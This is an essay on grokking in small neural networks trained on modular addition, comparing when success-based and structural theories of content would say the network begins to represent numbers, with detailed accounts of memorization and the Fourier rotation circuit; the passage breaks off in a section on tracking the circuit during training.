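# Grokking and number content: when structural and success-based theories say a network begins to represent numbers

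## The network, the sums and the question about content

In grokking, a neural network first learns to answer every example in its training set correctly, while doing little or no better than chance on other examples. Much later, and often abruptly, it starts to get the other examples right too. The best-studied case is a small network that learns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network answers from memory early in training, but by the end it uses a circuit that places numbers on circles and adds them by rotation.

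Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about what makes a system's internal state *about* something. Some explain it by the success of the behaviour that the state causes, and others by a resemblance between the system's inner structure and the structure of what it represents. The two kinds of theory seem to give different answers about when this network's states begin to be about numbers.

### The sums and the network

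Adding two whole numbers modulo p means adding them in the ordinary way, dividing by p and keeping the remainder. When p = 7, the only numbers are 0 to 6, and 3 + 5 gives 1, because 8 is one more than 7. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a clock, where the modulus is 12 and five hours after 8 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The full addition table for p = 7 has 49 entries, and each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one place.

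Unlike ordinary numbers, these numbers do not always keep their order when the same number is added to each. Adding 1 to 6 gives 0, so although 5 is greater than 3, 5 + 2 gives 0 while 3 + 2 gives 5. To be about a number here, a state would have to be about a position in a system of sums that wraps around, but it need not be about a quantity, such as how many apples are in a bowl.

The standard experiment comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They set p at 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. They picked 30 percent of these, about 3,830, as training pairs, the sums used to correct the network during training. The other 8,939 or so are held-out pairs, used only to test it. The network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in today's language models. It has roughly 226,000 weights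 (the adjustable numbers that training changes), or about 59 for every training pair.

Each number enters the network as its own token, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a single 1. The tokens differ only in the position of the 1. Any two tokens are the same distance apart, so the token for 5 is no closer to the token for 6 than to the token for 80. The input contains no information about a number's size or its place in an order.

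The practice goes back to Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who point out in *Grokking* that it makes multiplication modulo a prime p, leaving out 0, the same task for a network as addition modulo p − 1. For example, when p = 7, the numbers 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 are the successive powers of 3 modulo 7, starting from the power 0, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents modulo 6. So 3 × 2 = 6 is the sum 1 + 2 = 3 with the symbols renamed. The numerals are the experimenters' labels for the tokens, so if the network's states are about numbers at all, something other than those labels has to make them so.

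For each pair, the network produces 113 probabilities, one for each possible answer. *Accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the most probable answer is right, and random guessing would score a little under 1 percent. *Loss* is a finer measure, the average over pairs of the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. A network that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of about 4.7, and one that put nearly all of it on the right answers would have a loss near 0. If it put nearly all of it on wrong answers, the loss could be much higher than 4.7. Training changes the weights to lower the loss on the training pairs, and that loss can keep falling after accuracy has reached 100 percent.

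At every step, training also applies *weight decay*, which shrinks each weight by a small fixed fraction (0.1% under the settings of Nanda and colleagues). At that rate, a weight would halve in about 700 steps if the loss did nothing to maintain it. Solutions that need large weights are therefore harder to maintain.

Here, "the checker" means whatever compares the network's answer with a standard and corrects it. In this experiment the checker is the training loss, which is computed only on the training pairs, against labels that give the correct sums. Experimenters also test the network on held-out pairs, but its answers there never change the weights.

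### The late jump

Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022. They trained two-layer transformers on a dozen small operation tables, and compared the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. Their best-known run used division modulo 97 and trained on half of the table. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely moved before 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only near 1,000,000. Held-out loss rose for much of the time in between.

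Nanda and colleagues found the same pattern with addition modulo 113, from each of five random starting points. Training accuracy quickly reached 100 percent. Held-out accuracy stayed low for about the first 10,000 of 40,000 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training pairs), then rose to nearly 100 percent.

The two experiments differ in their use of weight decay. Power and colleagues left it out of their best-known run to show how late the jump can come. The networks of Nanda and colleagues never made the jump without weight decay or some other form of regularization, meaning some pressure in training towards simpler solutions. Pearce and colleagues mapped part of how the delay depends on the set-up by training over a thousand networks on an even simpler task, in which a network must tell whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 1s and 0s contain an odd number of 1s. With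 too little weight decay, the networks memorized the training answers and never generalized. With more, they memorized first and generalized later. With more still, they generalized straight away, and with too much they learned nothing.

The amount of data matters as well. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20 percent of the sums modulo 97 for training, because it finds that networks trained on larger shares generalize without the characteristic delay. Networks can therefore learn addition without memorizing first. Memorization comes first in runs where data are scarce and the pull on the weights is moderate, and the philosophical question requires such a run.

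*Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), a study of 960 training runs, justifies using such an artificial task by pointing to its finite table, which lets an experimenter test the network on every held-out input. This removes a familiar problem for philosophers, who can usually argue about what an animal or a large language model would have done in untested cases.

### Content and vehicle

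In philosophy, the *content* of a representation is what it is about. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses the word for the objects, properties and conditions that a representation refers to, and gives the example of a cook's thought that each person needs 150 grams of pasta. Representations can be wrong, and a theory of content must allow for this. For example, a man's false thought that it is not yet eight o'clock can explain why he misses his train. Shea takes a central use of content to be explaining success by correct representation and failure by misrepresentation.

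The *vehicle* is the physical or numerical state that carries the content. In a rat it may be a pattern of firing in the hippocampus, a brain area used in navigation. In a neural network it is a vector of activations (the values the network computes between input and answer) or of weights. It is easy to confuse vehicle and content in work on neural networks. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a forum post by a philosopher, shows that researchers sometimes use the word "feature" for something inside a network, such as a curve detector, and sometimes for something in the picture, such as a curve.

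In the adding network, one candidate vehicle is the vector that the network computes from the token for 5, whose content, if any, might be the number 5. Another is the pattern of activations just before the output, which might represent that the sum of the two inputs is 8. Whether such states have content affects how we describe the network's mistakes. Suppose that during the memorizing stage the network is given the held-out pair 40 and 90 and answers 62, when the right answer is 17. If its states are already about numbers, it may have misrepresented the sum. Otherwise, it has produced an output that the experimenters score as wrong, but it has not misrepresented anything.

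Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, separates two questions that are easy to conflate in this example: whether a state is a representation at all, and what it represents if it is one. Many philosophers treat these questions as relatively independent, while Shea holds that a theory has to answer both together. Martínez also gives the example of tree rings, from which an onlooker can tell a tree's age. Nothing in the tree reads the rings, so they represent nothing to the tree. Similarly, an experimenter may be able to work out from a vector which number went into the network, but that alone does not settle whether the vector stands for the number in the network's own workings.

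Two families of theories are meant to settle the question about content. On a *success theory*, a state's content is the condition under which the behaviour it causes succeeds. Shea describes David Papineau's version, which was made for beliefs and desires. On that version, a belief's content is roughly the condition under which the actions it prompts would satisfy the believer's desires.

On a *structural theory*, content depends on relations among vehicles that mirror relations among the things represented, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Shea warns that mirroring alone is too easy to find, so many structural theories also require *exploitation*, which means that the system's processing must be sensitive to the mirroring relation and its success must depend on that relation.

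### The puzzle

The apparent disagreement about the network can now be put as an argument.

1. The network answers the training pairs correctly at the memorizing stage, and it answers them correctly after the jump.
2. What produces the answers is different. At first it is a memorizing solution, meaning weights that give the right answer on the training pairs without a rule that covers the others. Later it is the Fourier circuit, the mechanism that adds by combining rotations.
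3. If success fixes content, then what fixes it is already there at the memorizing stage, and number content begins then.
4. If structure fixes content, then what fixes it arrives with the Fourier circuit, and number content begins only then.
5. So the two kinds of theory date the beginning of number content differently, by thousands of epochs.

The two sides could agree on every fact of the experiment, including the saved weights, activations and answers, and still give different dates for when the network begins to represent numbers. That makes the network a good test case, provided that the theories have the consequences described in steps 3 and 4.

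No published work seems to argue the question in this form. Shea's book came out four years before the first report of grokking, so any verdict about this network drawn from it is an inference from his theory. In the nearest philosophical discussion, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), Freeborn uses addition modulo 113 as an example but asks when a network *understands* its subject. One could deny that a memorizing network understands addition and still hold that its states are about numbers.

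The argument also depends on two assumptions that need testing. The first is that the network goes through a single transition that can be dated. Held-out accuracy does jump, but Nanda and colleagues found that the rotating mechanism grows gradually and is in place well before the jump. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports periodic patterns extracted from the weights of networks that had not yet generalized at all. Idealized networks built from those patterns already added with substantial accuracy. If the structure is there before the network makes much use of it, a structural theorist could choose more than one date for when the network begins to represent numbers.

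The second assumption is that each family gives a single verdict. Step 1 mentions only the training pairs, and the memorizing network nearly always fails on the held-out pairs. A success theorist therefore has to decide which pairs count, and also what success could be for a system with no desires to satisfy. A structural theorist who requires only that the network's states mirror the structure of the numbers may date the start of representation differently from one who also requires the network to exploit that mirroring. The families also overlap. Shea's theory gives structural correspondence a role only where it helps explain how the system achieves outcomes that learning or selection has stabilized, which puts a success condition inside a structural account.

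## How a memorizing network gets its sums right

A network that has only memorized its training pairs still computes each answer afresh. It applies the same weights to every pair, so even the memorized answers must come from arithmetic on the two input vectors rather than from a stored list of sums.

### From two tokens to an answer

A network with two layers of weights is enough to show how this works. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) trained one on 40 percent of the sums modulo 97. It too memorized first and generalized much later.

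When the tokens for a and b enter, each selects its own vector of first-layer weights, with one entry for every hidden unit (a unit between input and output that computes a single number). Each hidden unit adds its entry for a, its entry for b and a constant of its own. It passes the total on if that is positive, and otherwise passes on 0. The output weights then combine the activity of all the hidden units into a score for each possible answer c:

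score(c) = Σᵢ w(c, i) × max(0, u(i, a) + v(i, b) + k(i))

Here u and v are the first-layer entries, k is the constant, w is the output weight, and the sum runs over the hidden units i. The network's answer is the number with the highest score. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues works in much the same way, but it gives each number a vector of 128 entries, and an attention layer mixes the two vectors before 512 hidden units receive the result.

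Memorizing depends on the cut-off at 0. Without it, every score would be the sum of one amount that depends only on a and another that depends only on b, so no score could include an amount specific to the pair (3, 5). A single hidden unit with the cut-off can store that pair. For example, with p = 7, a hand-built unit can have an entry of 1 for 3 in first position, an entry of 1 for 5 in second position, 0 for everything else and a constant of −1. Its total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 on (3, 5), 0 on (3, 6), and −1 on (2, 6), which the cut-off turns into 0. If this unit has an output weight of 10 towards the answer 1, the network will answer (3, 5) correctly with a probability above 99.9 percent.

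The sum 2 + 6 also gives 1 modulo 7, but the new unit does not respond to it. All seven scores are 0, so the network can only guess. To get from the stored sum, 3 + 5, to this one, the network would need the information that 2 is one less than 3 and 6 is one more than 5, so that the differences cancel. Neither the tokens nor the unit contain that information. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that a memorizing model can assign unrelated parameters to many of the pairs it has seen.

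The network of Nanda and colleagues has 512 hidden units for about 3,830 training pairs, so it cannot give each pair its own unit. Each unit has to respond to many pairs, and the pattern of activity across all the units distinguishes one pair from another. The weights start out random, so these patterns are haphazard at first, but they differ from pair to pair. For each training pair, training strengthens the output weights from the active units to the right label and weakens those to other answers. This disturbs the outputs for other pairs that use some of the same units, and training repeats the corrections until the right label scores highest for every training pair.

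A network can memorize labels this way even when they are not sums. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) gave all 12,769 pairs modulo 113 random labels, with the same label for a pair and its mirror image, such as (3, 5) and (5, 3). The networks memorized these too, and larger networks memorized more of them.

Attention may make memorizing easier in a transformer. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, suspects that flexible attention lets a network treat particular pairs as special cases. When Yildirim forced the attention layer to weigh all tokens equally, the networks learned addition modulo 113 without the usual delay. But attention is not necessary for memorizing, since the two-layer network of Lyu and colleagues has no attention and still memorizes first.

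### Fitting by similarity

The standard theoretical account of this stage, developed in 2023 and 2024, compares early training to a *kernel method*, which answers a new case by its similarity to stored examples. The kernel is the formula for similarity, and it is fixed before any data is used. Learning only adjusts how much influence each stored example has.

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that the memorizing solutions seen in grokking are what theorists already called *lazy training*. In lazy training the weights move so little, relative to what matters for the output, that a straight-line approximation describes the network:

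f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

Let f(w, x) be the output for input x with weights w, and let w₀ be the starting weights. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) gives how much the output would change with a small change in each weight. These gradients are the network's features for x, and they stay fixed at their values from the random start. Two inputs are similar when the same weight changes would move both outputs, and the kernel measures this similarity as the dot product ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′).

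This kind of similarity is nearly useless for modular addition because it does not reflect whether two pairs have the same sum. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) made the reason precise. Training does not depend on which token stands for which number, so shuffling the tokens and training again would produce a shuffled version of the same kind of network. A kernel with this symmetry can depend only on whether two pairs share their first number, their second number, both or neither. Under such a kernel, (2, 6) is exactly as similar to (3, 5), which has the same sum, as it is to (4, 1), which does not.

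Mohamadi and colleagues proved that unless such a learner sees at least some fixed fraction of all the pairs, its expected squared error is at least half that of a predictor that always outputs 0. The theorem establishes only that this fraction exists, so it does not by itself settle what happens when the learner sees 30 percent of the pairs. They also point out that a large squared error need not mean low accuracy.

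Experiments give more direct evidence. Mohamadi and colleagues tracked the kernel of a two-layer network during training and found that it barely changed until the network had fitted the training pairs, then changed drastically. When they started from much smaller weights, which forces a network to change its features before it can fit anything, the delay disappeared. Kumar and colleagues also removed the delay in Nanda and colleagues' transformer by changing only the scale of the output.

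Actual kernel machines fail in the same way. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, fitted one to sums modulo 61 by solving for the stored influences exactly, so every training answer was right from the first round. Accuracy on sums outside the training set was near zero for several rounds and rose to 100 percent only after a separate procedure repeatedly adjusted the features to suit the task.

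Lyu and colleagues explained why the kernel stage can last so long. They proved that with large starting weights and small weight decay, a network stays at a kernel solution for a time proportional to log(starting scale) / (weight decay), then leaves it abruptly. During this time, weight decay shrinks the weights but barely changes their direction, so the features persist. The proof assumes smooth networks, so it doesn't cover the network in their own modular-addition experiment, which has a cut-off at 0.

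Later work broadly keeps this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow drift away from it, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the first phase as fitting the data without fundamentally changing the internal representations. But the account does not cover every case of grokking. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) produced the delay in linear regression, where there are no features to learn. The representations may also change slightly during memorization, since some memorizing networks already have faint periodic patterns in their weights.

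### Worse than guessing

A network that only stored its training pairs in a table would score at chance on held-out pairs. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) includes such a table as a control, with the usual 3,830 training pairs modulo 113. The table gives all 113 possible answers the same score on every held-out pair, so breaking the ties at random gets 1 in 113 right, or about 79 out of 8,939.

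Trained networks can do much worse than guessing. The networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* were trained on addition modulo 97. When their training accuracy first reached 99 percent, their held-out accuracy averaged 0.0000 over 15 runs. Guessing would have got about 68 of the roughly 6,600 held-out pairs right.

The likely reason lies in the addition table. The held-out pair 40 and 90, for example, sums to 17 modulo 113. No other pair with 40 first or 90 second has that sum, so the label 17 never occurs with either number in that position during training. About 34 training pairs have 40 first and about 34 others have 90 second, all with labels other than 17. If a learner judges this pair by the training pairs that share a number with it in the same position, it has about 68 examples to go by, and all of them count towards a wrong answer.

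A formula in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) may explain how this gets into the weights. It describes how the vector for each number first moves when training starts from small weights. The leading term pushes the vector towards the output weights of the labels that occur with that number, and away from the average of all the output weights. The vector for 40 therefore comes to favour the 34 or so labels it has occurred with over the rest, including 17. The vector for 90 does the same. If training covered the whole table, every label would occur equally often with 40, and this push would cancel out. Wang and colleagues derived the formula for another purpose, so applying it to held-out answers is an inference.

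Two further results fit this explanation. When Wang and colleagues trained without weight decay on 80 percent of the pairs, a tenth of them with random labels, the network ended with 100 percent accuracy on the training pairs and 0 percent on the held-out sums. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, held-out accuracy at the end of memorizing rose slightly, to 0.1 percent, when 30 percent of the training labels were random. We would expect this rise if the network fails on held-out sums because the right label never occurs with either number in training, since random labels sometimes put it there by chance.

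A memorizing network can get some held-out pairs right. The network in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) first adds its two inputs together, so it gives the same answer for (3, 5) and (5, 3). Its held-out accuracy fell from 5 percent to 0 early in training, then rose to around 70 percent by the end of the memorizing stage. The pairs it got right were training pairs in reverse order, and it failed completely on pairs that had not appeared in training in either order. A held-out score well above chance can therefore result from the way a network combines its inputs, even if the network hasn't learned which sums are equal.

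### A table with shared parts

People often call a memorizing network a lookup table, and the comparison is good in one respect. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that a memorizing solution has to change with nearly every pair added to the training set, whereas a general one can stay the same. They also model memorizing as a literal table in a simulation, but note that in real networks it is a learned mechanism. This difference matters more here than it does for their purposes, and it limits what one can take from Ned Block's thought experiment about a machine that converses by looking up stored replies.

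A literal table stores the entries for (3, 5) and (3, 6) separately, so one could erase the first without affecting the second, and nothing in the table corresponds to 3 as such. The network instead uses the same vector for the token 3 whatever the other number is. About 34 training answers depend on that vector in each position. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, a single 128-entry vector serves both positions, so nearly 68 answers depend on it. If an experimenter replaced it with the vector for 4, the network would treat every sum containing 3 as a sum containing 4. The below-chance scores are a sign of this sharing, because what the network learns about 40 in some sums affects its answers to others.

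The memorizing network's vector for 3 is a candidate vehicle for representing that number, which a literal table would not have. But the network has this vector before training begins. Each number starts with its own vector of random entries, and the network uses that vector for every pair containing the number. If a distinct and reusable state were enough for number content, the untrained network would already have number content.

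Memorizing adds a connection to the right answers. Training corrects the network until the vectors for 3 and 5 jointly produce the label 1. On the kernel account, however, the vectors for 3 and 4 still have no useful relation to each other. They remain much as the random start left them, no closer to each other than to the vector for 80.

An experimenter can easily miss this gap. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* also averages the scores of its pure table over all pairs with the same sum, and the averaged scores give the right answer for every held-out pair. But grouping the pairs by their sum requires addition, which the experimenters did themselves.

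## How the trained network adds by rotation

By the end of training, the network turns each number into a rotation and combines the two rotations. Pairs with the same sum, such as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6, which it earlier handled as unrelated cases, now lead to the same result. This mechanism is called the Fourier circuit, after the mathematical method of breaking a pattern down into waves.

### Numbers as angles

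The circuit places the numbers from 0 to p − 1 at p equally spaced points on a circle, with the number a at the angle 2πka/p, where 2π is one full turn. The whole number k, called the *frequency*, sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes. With k = 1, a step is 1/p of a turn, as on a clock face. With k = 2, a step is twice as far, so the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go around the circle twice. For any k, p steps make k full turns and end back at the start, so the wrap-around in modular addition needs no separate calculation.

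Writing θ for 2πk/p, the circuit has four steps:

1. It replaces a with the two coordinates of its point on the circle, cos(θa) and sin(θa), and does the same for b.
2. It combines these into the coordinates of the sum's point, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(θ(a + b)) = cos(θa)cos(θb) − sin(θa)sin(θb)
   sin(θ(a + b)) = sin(θa)cos(θb) + cos(θa)sin(θb)
3. It scores each possible answer c by how closely c's point matches the sum's point:
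   cos(θ(a + b − c)) = cos(θ(a + b))cos(θc) + sin(θ(a + b))sin(θc)
4. It repeats this for a few values of k, the key frequencies, and adds up the scores. The answer is the c with the highest total.

The first step is easy for a network to learn because each token already has its own vector, and training can put any values into that vector, including cosines and sines. The third step is also easy because cos(θc) and sin(θc) are fixed numbers for each c and can serve as output weights.

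The second step is harder because it multiplies a value that depends on a by a value that depends on b, which a layer that only weights and adds its inputs cannot do. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, part of the multiplication happens in the attention layer. An attention head outputs a weighted average of what it takes from the two number tokens. Here the weights rise and fall as cosine waves in a and b, so the output contains products of waves. Two of the four heads do this, each at one frequency, while the other two mainly make the waves larger. The hidden units compute further products, using the same cut-off at 0 that made memorizing possible.

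### A worked sum

When p = 7 and k = 1, each step is about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 sits at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434), and 5 sits at 257.1 degrees, with coordinates (−0.223, −0.975). The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975), which is about 0.623. The second gives about 0.782. The point (0.623, 0.782) lies at 51.4 degrees, the position of 1, which is 3 + 5 modulo 7.

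The table gives the score of every possible answer. The entries are rounded separately, so some totals differ by 0.001 from the sum of their parts.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **2** | **3** |
| 2 | 0.623 | −0.223 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 | −0.5 |
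| 5 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.277 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.223 | −0.901 | −1.123 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but 0 and 2 score close behind because they are its neighbours on the circle. With k = 2 the numbers go around in a different order, 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, and the neighbours of 1 are now 4 and 5. Adding the two scores gives 1 the full 2 points and the next-highest answers 0.401. With all three frequencies added together, every wrong answer scores −0.5. If the network turned these scores directly into probabilities, the right answer would get about 31 percent with one frequency, 59 percent with two and 85 percent with three.

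### Why several frequencies help

The problem of close neighbours is far worse when p = 113. With a single frequency, the right answer scores 1 and the closest wrong answer always scores 0.998. Changing the frequency only changes which number that wrong answer is. To put 99 percent of its probability on the right answer, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by more than 3,000. That would take large weights, which weight decay keeps shrinking.

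The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is one short of 113, a full turn. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so the two scores add to almost zero, far below the correct answer's total. An answer that is 16 too high scores well at both frequencies, but frequency 52 gives it about −0.65.

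For the held-out pair 40 and 90, the correct sum is 17 modulo 113. If the five frequencies had equal weight, 17 would score 5, and its closest rivals, 1 and 33, would score about 2.59. The answer 62, which a memorizing network might give, would score about −0.85. These scores would be the same if the pair had been in the training set, because the circuit applies the same formula to every pair. With a single frequency of five times the weight, the right answer would lead by less than 0.01 instead of 2.41.

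The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with the modulus. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that randomly chosen frequencies are enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones if their number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, the paper's formula implies that six random frequencies give at least a 90 percent chance that the right answer will beat every wrong one by more than a tenth of the top score. For a modulus ten times as large, eight would be enough. The paper also reports frequency counts from trained networks, which a logarithmic curve fitted well. Solutions with a single frequency exist, but they seldom turned up in training.

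The frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 have no special meaning. For a prime modulus, every frequency places the numbers on the same set of points in a different order, and networks trained from other random starts learn other frequencies.

### What the circuit mirrors

The structural side of the puzzle depends on a correspondence between an operation on numbers, addition, and an operation on the circuit's vehicles, combining rotations. Rotating by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the same result as rotating by the angle for a + b. Mathematicians call such a correspondence a *homomorphism*.

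The network has two kinds of vehicles. The vector for each input number carries that number's angles, one for each key frequency, and the pattern of activity across the hidden units carries the angles of the sum. After the network processes 3 and 5, this pattern encodes the angles of 1, though in a different layer from the input vector for 1. The pairs (2, 6) and (4, 4) lead to the same angles. The memorizing network had no common state for pairs with equal sums.

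The circuit mirrors addition but not the size of numbers. At frequency 14, for example, the nearest neighbours of 0 on the circle are 8 and 105, so distance on the circle doesn't match the ordinary difference between two numbers.

A correspondence of this sort is easy to find if we can define the operation ourselves. An experimenter could take the memorizing network's random vectors and define an operation that maps the vectors for 3 and 5 to the vector for 1, and likewise for every other pair. This operation would mirror addition perfectly, but the network would not carry it out. The Fourier circuit is different because the network itself combines the rotations in computing its answer, and experiments can test whether it does.

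### The evidence from the trained network

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues tested the rotation account on one fully trained transformer. They first measured how much of each frequency the number vectors contained. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any notable degree, and the later layers made significant use of five.

They then looked at the weights that lead from the 512 hidden units to the 113 scores. If the circuit is as described, these weights should depend on only ten patterns of activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Ten patterns reproduced the weights with an error under 0.55 percent of their size. The researchers also measured the strength of each pattern for all pairs of inputs. The cosine or sine of the sum's angle explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variation in that strength.

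Most individual hidden units also fitted the description. For 433 of the 512, waves of a single frequency and their products explained over 85 percent of the variation in activity. The output weights were also divided by frequency. For example, the 44 units associated with frequency 14 affected the scores only through waves of that frequency.

The network produces more than 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair. A weighted sum of five cosines, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for the five key frequencies k, explained 95 percent of the variation in these scores. Replacing the scores with this sum reduced the loss on held-out pairs from 0.00000024 to about a fifth of that.

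Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation to test whether the network depends on the circles, which a good fit alone would not show. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores raised the loss sharply. Removing any other single frequency did no harm, and removing all the others at once lowered the loss by 70 percent. When they blocked the ten patterns through which the hidden units affect the scores and left the rest of the hidden activity in place, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the loss of about 4.7 from giving every answer equal probability.

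These removals are the strongest evidence for the circuit. They rule out the possibility that the fully trained network still gets its answers from memory and that the circles are a by-product. The components outside the key frequencies slightly hindered the network rather than providing a second source of right answers.

### How the mechanism varies

Later researchers found that networks can combine the two points on the circle in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method described above the Clock and contrasted it with the Pizza, in which the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, halfway between the points.

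With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs (0, 1), (2, 6), (3, 5) and (4, 4) all add up to 1, and their averages lie on one straight line through the centre. Pairs with a different sum fall on a different line. The network therefore only has to determine which line the average is on, and it can do this without multiplying, by using absolute values, which hidden units with a cut-off at 0 compute easily.

The drawback is that the distance from the centre varies. The average for (4, 4) lies on the circle itself, but the one for (2, 6) lies only 0.223 of the way out. In the Pizza, every score shrinks by this factor:

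score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

For 2 + 6, the right answer scores 0.223 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.139, whereas a Clock would give 1 and 0.623. On a circle with twelve numbers, the sums of some pairs can't be recovered at all. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both pairs average to the centre even though their sums are different. Using several frequencies helps here too, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network with p = 59 to a single circle, it answered 32.8 percent of pairs correctly. With three circles it reached 91.4 percent, while a Clock network reached 100 percent.

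In their experiments, the strength of attention largely decided which method a network learned. Networks with fixed, uniform attention learned the Pizza, and networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this contrast. In both a Clock and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, they found that the values entering the hidden units formed a filled disc, as the Pizza method predicts. They found the same in hundreds of networks they trained themselves, and concluded that the pure Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". In networks that receive the two numbers' vectors side by side, rather than averaged or added, the values instead formed a doughnut-shaped surface, with one angle for each number.

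This dispute matters for identifying exactly which state in the middle of the network stands for the sum. It matters less for whether the network adds by rotation, because both groups agree that the inputs lie on circles and that the output scores depend on the angle of a + b − c. In the Pizza algorithm, the scores also depend on the distance between a and b.

The waves can also be cruder than cosines. The networks in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* have one hidden layer and no separate layer of number vectors. Most of their hidden units learned input weights close to a square wave, with roughly one positive value for numbers on one half of the circle and one negative value for the rest. These weights distinguish little more than which half each number is on. But the unit's output weights follow a wave whose starting angle is the sum of the starting angles of its two input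 waves, so on average the unit favours the correct sum. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how imprecise units of this general kind can produce exact answers. Units that share a frequency have starting angles spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel when their outputs are added.

The number of frequencies a network uses depends partly on its architecture. The square-wave networks, trained modulo 97, used all 48 available frequencies about equally. McCracken and colleagues found that adding a second hidden layer or a trainable vector for each number sharply reduces the frequency count. This is consistent with the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which used five frequencies.

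The learning rule, the method that turns errors into weight changes, also affects how many hidden units carry the computation. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared many learning rules on addition modulo 31. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same kind of Fourier computation, but the number of units involved varied widely. Standard training effectively used about 154 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer. Rescaling the corrections to be equally large for every unit raised that number to 254.

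The number of frequencies changed less. Networks trained in the standard way needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 possible frequencies to recover 95 percent of their held-out accuracy. Networks trained with deep feedback control, in which a controller steers the network towards the right output during training, needed 9.3. Networks can therefore implement the same relation between rotations and sums with quite different sets of vehicles.

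Sager and colleagues also found a looser fit than Nanda and colleagues did. Waves in a + b − c explained only 57 percent of the variation in the scores under standard training, and 42 percent when the corrections were equal. But in both cases the fitted waves alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair. The unexplained part differed from one random start to another, so it probably does not contain a second method of adding that all the networks share.

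Some successful networks do not place their numbers on neat circles. Zhong and colleagues applied a strict test of circularity to one-layer transformers that answered every held-out pair correctly, and only about a third passed. In others, the number vectors lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left the workings of those networks for later study. A network can also answer correctly without relying on a small set of frequencies. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) shows how to build a network with 2p² hidden units that reproduces any table of answers, not just sums, and whose weights favour no frequency.

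## When the Fourier structure forms and when it starts to be used

Most of the evidence for the Fourier circuit comes from networks that had finished training, but the circuit grows for thousands of epochs before the single jump in held-out accuracy. Some networks have traces of it in their weights when they have only just memorized their training pairs.

### Tracking the circuit during training

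Accuracy is a poor measure of a circuit's growth because it hardly changes while the circuit forms. Nanda and colleagues therefore measured how well their network performed at each point in training using only part of its output. They wrote the network's output scores as a sum of waves in a and b, then separated the waves at the finished network's five key frequencies from the rest.

*Restricted loss* is the network's loss when the researchers remove everything from its scores except a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the circuit gives the right answers on its own.

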